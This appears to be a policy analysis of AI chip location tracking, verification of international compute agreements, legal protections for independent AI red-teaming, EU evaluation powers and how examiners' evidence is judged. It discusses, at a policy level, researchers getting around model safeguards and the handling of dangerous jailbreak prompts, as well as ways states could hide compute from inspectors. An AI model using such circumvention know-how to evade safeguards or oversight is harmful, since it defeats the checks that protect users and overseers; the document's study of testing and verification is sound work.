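The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that such checks could run purely in software, soon and fairly cheaply. Nvidia has since built something similar. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that reports which country a chip is in, and customers could choose whether to install it. According to Chinascope, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating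 with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as ordinary internet location services. Nvidia says that it can't use the software to control the chips. Because installation is optional, the software will mostly locate the chips of customers who have no reason to hide where they are.

A law could make some form of check compulsory. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism". This could mean location pings, inspections or statements from the companies.

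The companies that sell the chips and those that sell the tracking technology disagree about whether location tracking can work, and both have money at stake. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Sputnik notes that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location-tracking technology. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's own demonstrations are better evidence that at least a basic version is feasible than Foster's recollection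 is.

Supporters spent the second half of 2026 trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved the plan (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress had not yet passed the combined bill. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced expanded export-control programmes, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress (Dille (2026), *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

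The law's wording will matter a great deal. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knows the date of an audit could bring missing chips back for the day or borrow others. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and checking serial numbers would only catch the borrowed chips.

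CSET's researchers favour pings run by a trusted third party, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases. They conclude that this system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has "significant shortcomings" that the debate has largely neglected. One practical difficulty is the number of false leads. If inspectors were tracking a million chips and 1% failed to respond for innocent reasons, they would have 10,000 innocent cases to investigate as well as any smuggled chips.

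Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a more basic objection, which is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by somebody with ties to China. This objection is correct, but the article goes too far in calling location tracking infeasible at scale, given what Nvidia has already built. The export rules also depend on more than geography. Guidance from BIS (2026) discusses a licence requirement that covers some buyers outside the restricted countries.

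### Looking for a project that a country wants to hide

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect whether a country has secretly broken an international agreement not to train models with more than a certain amount of computation. The other countries could use five of these, grouped as "national technical means", without permission.

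| Method | What it might reveal | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Cooling equipment, heat, construction | An underground site, or one that releases its heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | A secret site or training run | A small staff under tight control |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained heavy use of electricity | A site inside a power plant |
| Customs data | More chips than the known sites need | Older chips, or chips made at home |
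| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Shell companies |

Wasil and colleagues judge that these methods can plausibly detect large AI facilities, but that a country could disguise a data centre as another kind of plant or split the work among smaller sites. They expect energy measurements to reveal only large violations. Because no single method is foolproof, they recommend combining several so that one might detect what another misses.

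If each of the five methods had a 50% chance of missing a secret site, and their failures were unrelated, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. In practice, they would often fail together. A front company can mislead both customs officers and banks, and a site inside a power plant may look normal to satellites and to anyone watching the electricity grid. Still, some methods catch what others miss. Customs data would not have revealed the Huawei processors at Horinger, since they didn't need to cross a border, but the cooling towers are easy to see.

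Whistleblowers might provide the most detailed evidence, because an employee can know what the chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who report financial wrongdoing. Three people received a total of $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Their information led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. But their own government wanted the information. An engineer who exposed a secret government project could expect prison, and would have to trust a foreign power's promise of protection.

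The size of the forbidden project matters more than any of these details. The largest training runs in 2024 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Wasil and colleagues, so V3's was about a third as large. A country would struggle to hide a second Abilene, but a 3 MW cluster is far below 100 MW, the level under which Epoch AI warns that sites become easy to miss. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit on the very largest training runs, but they would be close to useless for enforcing one set at V3's level.

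### What inspectors could do with permission

The other five methods on Wasil and colleagues' list need cooperation. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and developers' offices if the country let them in. Chips could report their locations or raise an alarm when used for a forbidden purpose if manufacturers built them to do so. Wasil and colleagues caution that governments may see inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and that nobody has yet shown how well some of the hardware methods would work.

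Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go into more detail about what inspectors would have to establish. They would need to confirm that the work a country declared was what its chips had really done, that the known data centres had no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough by itself:

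| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip computed | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
| Taps on the network | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Suitable devices and tests still need development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computation | Inspectors need a good estimate of the chips' efficiency |
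| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | Other countries can't easily check it |

Only intelligence work is clearly possible without the other side's agreement. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, whereas Wasil and colleagues put remote sensing first among their national technical means. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because satellite images can help to find a building, but most of what Baker and colleagues want to verify happens inside it.

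The sensors would improve on the arithmetic for V3, because inspectors with a trusted power meter would know how long the chips had been working without taking the developer's word for it. They could also repeat part of the training on their own computers to see whether it gave the declared result. But they would still need to know how efficiently the chips had run. If they accepted anything from 17% to 35% of peak speed as normal, a developer could declare the lower figure, run the chips at the higher one, and hide as much computation as it declared. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

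Their list also includes a way to check that a finished chip matches its design, so that a country can trust the chip's security features. Puschner and colleagues made a start by comparing chips with their layout files, but their method missed some changes, even on chips several generations behind today's AI processors.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident that they would catch violations, and say they found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. For now, they say, the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain, and a determined country could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their optimism applies only to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. V3's final run, which used 2,048 chips for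 just under two months, would be at or below the lower edge of that range.

Inspections carry risks even when they work. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could leak or steal valuable models, and that a body able to monitor the world's AI chips would hold a dangerous amount of power. A country could also obey a limit on computation and still build something harmful, because FLOP measure how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do.

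A country that has something to hide may refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a violation, as inspectors do under nuclear agreements. This works only if the country has signed an agreement. A company that has made no such promise can turn an examiner away for ordinary commercial reasons, so its refusal is little evidence that it is hiding something.

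## Who may carry out such examinations, and when is their evidence trusted?

An AI company can keep inspectors out of its data centres, but it sells almost anyone access to its models. It limits what customers do with that access mainly through its terms of service, which it can enforce by closing an account or going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, including ways around a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers involved, so outsiders can't check most of these cases.

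In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, who also worked on the paper, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen twice and added a warning about legal action to its terms. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project.

The bans cost Southen money but didn't prevent the research. They would probably deter a university researcher who needs the same account for other work, but do little to stop a criminal who can open another.

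Researchers who download a model's weights don't risk having an account closed, which is one reason so much independent testing has used Meta's Llama models. Under the Llama 2 licence, however, people lost their right to use the model if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, forbids getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. Researchers asked for one to test AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs, but the Office refused in October 2024.

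The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives reasons for the refusal that are more favourable to researchers than the refusal itself suggests. The researchers had named three kinds of lock, which were user accounts, limits on how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and the model's safeguards. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this doesn't count as breaking a lock. A request limit requires the customer to slow down, not to supply a key. A prompt worded to get past the safeguards goes through the system like any other prompt.

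The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, concluded that the research described was unlikely to violate section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have helped, because the company could still close the account. The Register added that this was not an approval of breaking a platform's terms, and that hacking into a login system could well be illegal.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, agreed that the law didn't reach most of this research. But it thought certain prompts might count as breaking a lock, and it supported an exemption. The Register has the better argument about accounts, but researchers still have to consider that a court might agree with the NTIA about prompts.

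Several existing exemptions help with other kinds of examination. One covers good-faith security research. Another lets people investigate whether a product contains free and open-source programs in breach of their licences. This could help with copied code but perhaps not with copied weights, because in 2024 it was still unsettled whether copyright protects a model. A third, new in 2024, lets vehicle owners and lessees, or people acting for them, retrieve their vehicles' operating data. That would help a Tesla owner after a crash, but the exemption doesn't mention people the car injured.

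The next round has begun. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security research exemption is on the Office's list of renewal petitions, so it will probably continue until October 2030. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was stopping them. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

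Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people for unauthorised access to a computer. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under this law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Somebody who tests whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to women, for example, isn't looking for a security flaw. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue. Longpre and colleagues note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

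### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who tests their systems in good faith and follows their rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close these testers' accounts for doing so, or at least to offer a proper appeal. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, so that the company being tested would not choose its own examiners.

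One objection is that if a company exempts researchers from its rules, people who want dangerous information will claim to be researchers. To deal with this, the paper proposes judging people afterwards by what they did. A tester who published instructions for a weapon, or failed to report a flaw, would lose the protection, and neither promise would excuse a crime.

That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a dangerous request when it arrives. Approving researchers in advance would solve part of the problem, but it would cause delay and alert the company that a test is coming. Many of the tests that outsiders run, however, involve no dangerous requests. For example, a customer might check which model they have bought by asking it a thousand times to "name a random colour". The answers wouldn't help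 anyone build a weapon, so misuse is a poor reason to close that customer's account.

Software companies also objected to the proposed copyright exemption. ACT, a trade association for app developers, argued that the exemption had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets", and that policymakers should settle questions of security, privacy and intellectual property first. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because Carlini and colleagues recovered part of two OpenAI models through the public interface. But OpenAI had approved that work, which suggests a company can manage this risk without banning the research.

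Developers have only partly adopted such protections. OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise of protection much less useful to researchers whose findings could embarrass the company. None of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

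In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for its customers to adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else sues them. The announcement listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but didn't name any company that had adopted the terms. The promises cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a reseller could permit tests of its own service but couldn't promise that the underlying model's developer wouldn't object.

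Developers also invite some outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already run reward programmes for reports of safety flaws, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, but it chooses them and commissions their work, which for some members is as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, so a customer checking whether a model matches its advertising might not qualify.

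### Access by order in the European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models to check that they comply with the Act or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

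Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how a developer must provide access, how the European Commission selects experts, and how it protects confidential information. They also cover the developer's written response to preliminary findings and proceedings that can end in a fine. CMS, a law firm, reported that the draft rules would let the Commission require access to a model's weights and to the computers that host it. Under separate Commission rules, members of the scientific panel that supports this work should be independent of every AI provider.

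With these powers, a regulator could answer questions that no customer can, such as whether a harmful answer came from the model or from a filter around it. But the developer would still supply the material, so the regulator would need to check that it had received the model that customers use. Volkswagen's cars passed their official test because regulators measured them only in the laboratory. Outsiders' methods are well suited to checking that the models match. The regulator could open an ordinary account, send the same prompts to the public service and to the copy it had received, and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the two sets of answers.

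### What each examiner wants

Every examiner has some interest in the result, which could influence the work. That interest matters less the more of the work readers can check for themselves.

| Examiner | Interest in the result | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Sells its analyses | The die, if they can buy the same chip |
| Ukraine's defence intelligence service | Wants tighter sanctions on Russia | Photographs and serial numbers, but not the code from the Molniya drone |
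| Anthropic, testing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Competes with Z.ai | The results for GLM-5.3, since its weights are public |
| Gao and colleagues | One co-founded a company in the test | The whole method, for about a dollar per audit |
| Conflict Armament Research | Receives money from governments that support Ukraine | Photographs and measurements, but not the sales records behind a trace |

A rival has the strongest motive to exaggerate, but it may also be the only party that can recognise its own work. Only the MiniCPM team could have tested Llama3-V on unpublished pictures of bamboo slips. The team made its accusation much more credible by posting a copy of the disputed weights so that others could examine them.

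Customers pay a commercial laboratory for accuracy, so a false finding about a famous chip would be expensive for it. They also pay for exclusivity, so the public sees few of its images. An intelligence service at war has less to lose from an error that helps its side, and it chooses which wrecks to show.

Academics are sometimes less neutral than they look. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. A researcher who hopes to be invited again has a reason to study a mild flaw instead of an embarrassing one. This evidence comes from informal conversations and leaves out people who never started such research, so it shows that the concern exists but not how often it changes what researchers publish.

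Developers' own tests deserve the same scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists argued that neither the US government nor independent researchers could validate companies' internal safety tests, because the companies don't release evaluations that others can reproduce. Government institutes have since tested many models, but that doesn't make companies' unpublished tests easier to repeat.

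### Should the developer hear first?

An examiner who asks the developer for a response before publishing a finding can correct errors before they damage anyone. The developer may know of an innocent explanation or a mistake in the test. Z.ai's model, for instance, did worse on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that the company recommends. Conflict Armament Research considers governments' objections for 28 days before it releases a finding, and the European rules let developers respond before the Commission reaches a decision.

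Security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days so the company can fix it. In its policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, but adds that it asks "only to coordinate on the timing".

Delaying publication is worth it for a dangerous flaw, because publishing early could help attackers, but the delay also gives the developer time to change the evidence. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, about one in eight model endpoints would change during a 90-day wait. Volkswagen updated its software after California's regulator began asking questions, and the update made the cars better at recognising a test.

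An examiner can reduce this risk by collecting and sealing the evidence before contacting the developer. Examiners also have much less reason to wait 90 days before publishing when a reseller sells one model under another's name. Publication wouldn't help an attacker, and customers would keep paying for the wrong product during the wait. A few days would be enough to ask the reseller for an explanation.

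### From a screenshot to evidence

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. A useful record contains the exact request, the settings, the time, the address of the service, the version label it returned and the complete reply. It should also include failed attempts. Suppose an examiner asks a model for something dangerous 200 times and gets it once. That one transcript refutes a claim that the model never answers such requests, but publishing it alone would hide that only 0.5% of the attempts succeeded.

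The examiner can compute a hash of the whole record and deposit it with a third party. This shows that nobody has altered the record since the deposit, but not that the model wrote the answers. The best support for the model's authorship is for a second examiner to get the same behaviour from a separate account before the provider changes the model.

If a case reaches court, the provider's logs may settle the question. Those logs need checking too, as the plaintiffs in the Florida crash case found when data from the car's computer contradicted Tesla's account of its servers. Because the plaintiffs' specialist worked from a forensic copy, Tesla couldn't argue that the examination had changed the data.

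An examiner can't compute a hash of a circuit board, so physical evidence depends more heavily on the chain of custody.

A statistical test also needs a stated error rate. American federal judges can consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit an expert's evidence. The rate also determines how much a positive result should change anyone's mind. The identity test that Zhang and colleagues used caught 95% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so a flag is about 32 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest service:

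0.95 / 0.03 ≈ 32

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 32. If 1% of services cheat, a flagged service has only about a 24% chance of being one of them. If an employee's leaked email had already raised the probability of cheating to 50%, the same flag would raise it to about 97%.

An expert who tells a court that the test is "97% accurate" hides this difference. It is better to report both error rates and leave the court to weigh the other evidence. The expert should also explain where the rates came from, because a reseller's lawyer could reasonably ask whether a test that worked on the researchers' own services works as well on other people's.

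Regulators can act on weaker evidence than a court needs for a judgment, because they can investigate further. The road tests of the Volkswagens couldn't show why the cars polluted so much, but they gave regulators a good reason to demand an explanation. A 24% chance that a reseller is cheating would be far too low to justify a fine, but high enough to justify a letter asking to see its invoices.

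### When examiners hide part of the evidence

Examiners withhold details for several reasons. Conflict Armament Research obscures some markings while it traces a part, because a smuggler who recognised a serial number could warn the supplier. Researchers who find ways around a model's safeguards often publish only a few examples and abbreviate the harmful answers, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's record. An examiner may keep test questions private so that a provider can't train a cheap model to pass the test.

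Each of these is a good reason to withhold details, but withholding them leaves the reader less able to check the evidence. How much that matters depends on who has seen the missing part. The manufacturer that receives a trace request sees the full serial number and is best placed to say whether it is wrong. An examiner can likewise give a dangerous prompt to the developer and a government institute, and publish only the number of attempts and the success rate. If either repeats the test and gets the same rate, the public has good reason to believe the published figure without seeing the prompt.

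Ukraine may have good military reasons not to publish the code from the Molniya drone, but it could seek the same kind of confirmation by showing the files to an allied country's laboratory.

Some secrets also matter less over time. Investigators have less reason to hide the marking once they have finished a trace, and a prompt that defeats a hosted model becomes much less dangerous when the developer fixes or retires that model. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on them may stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses them.
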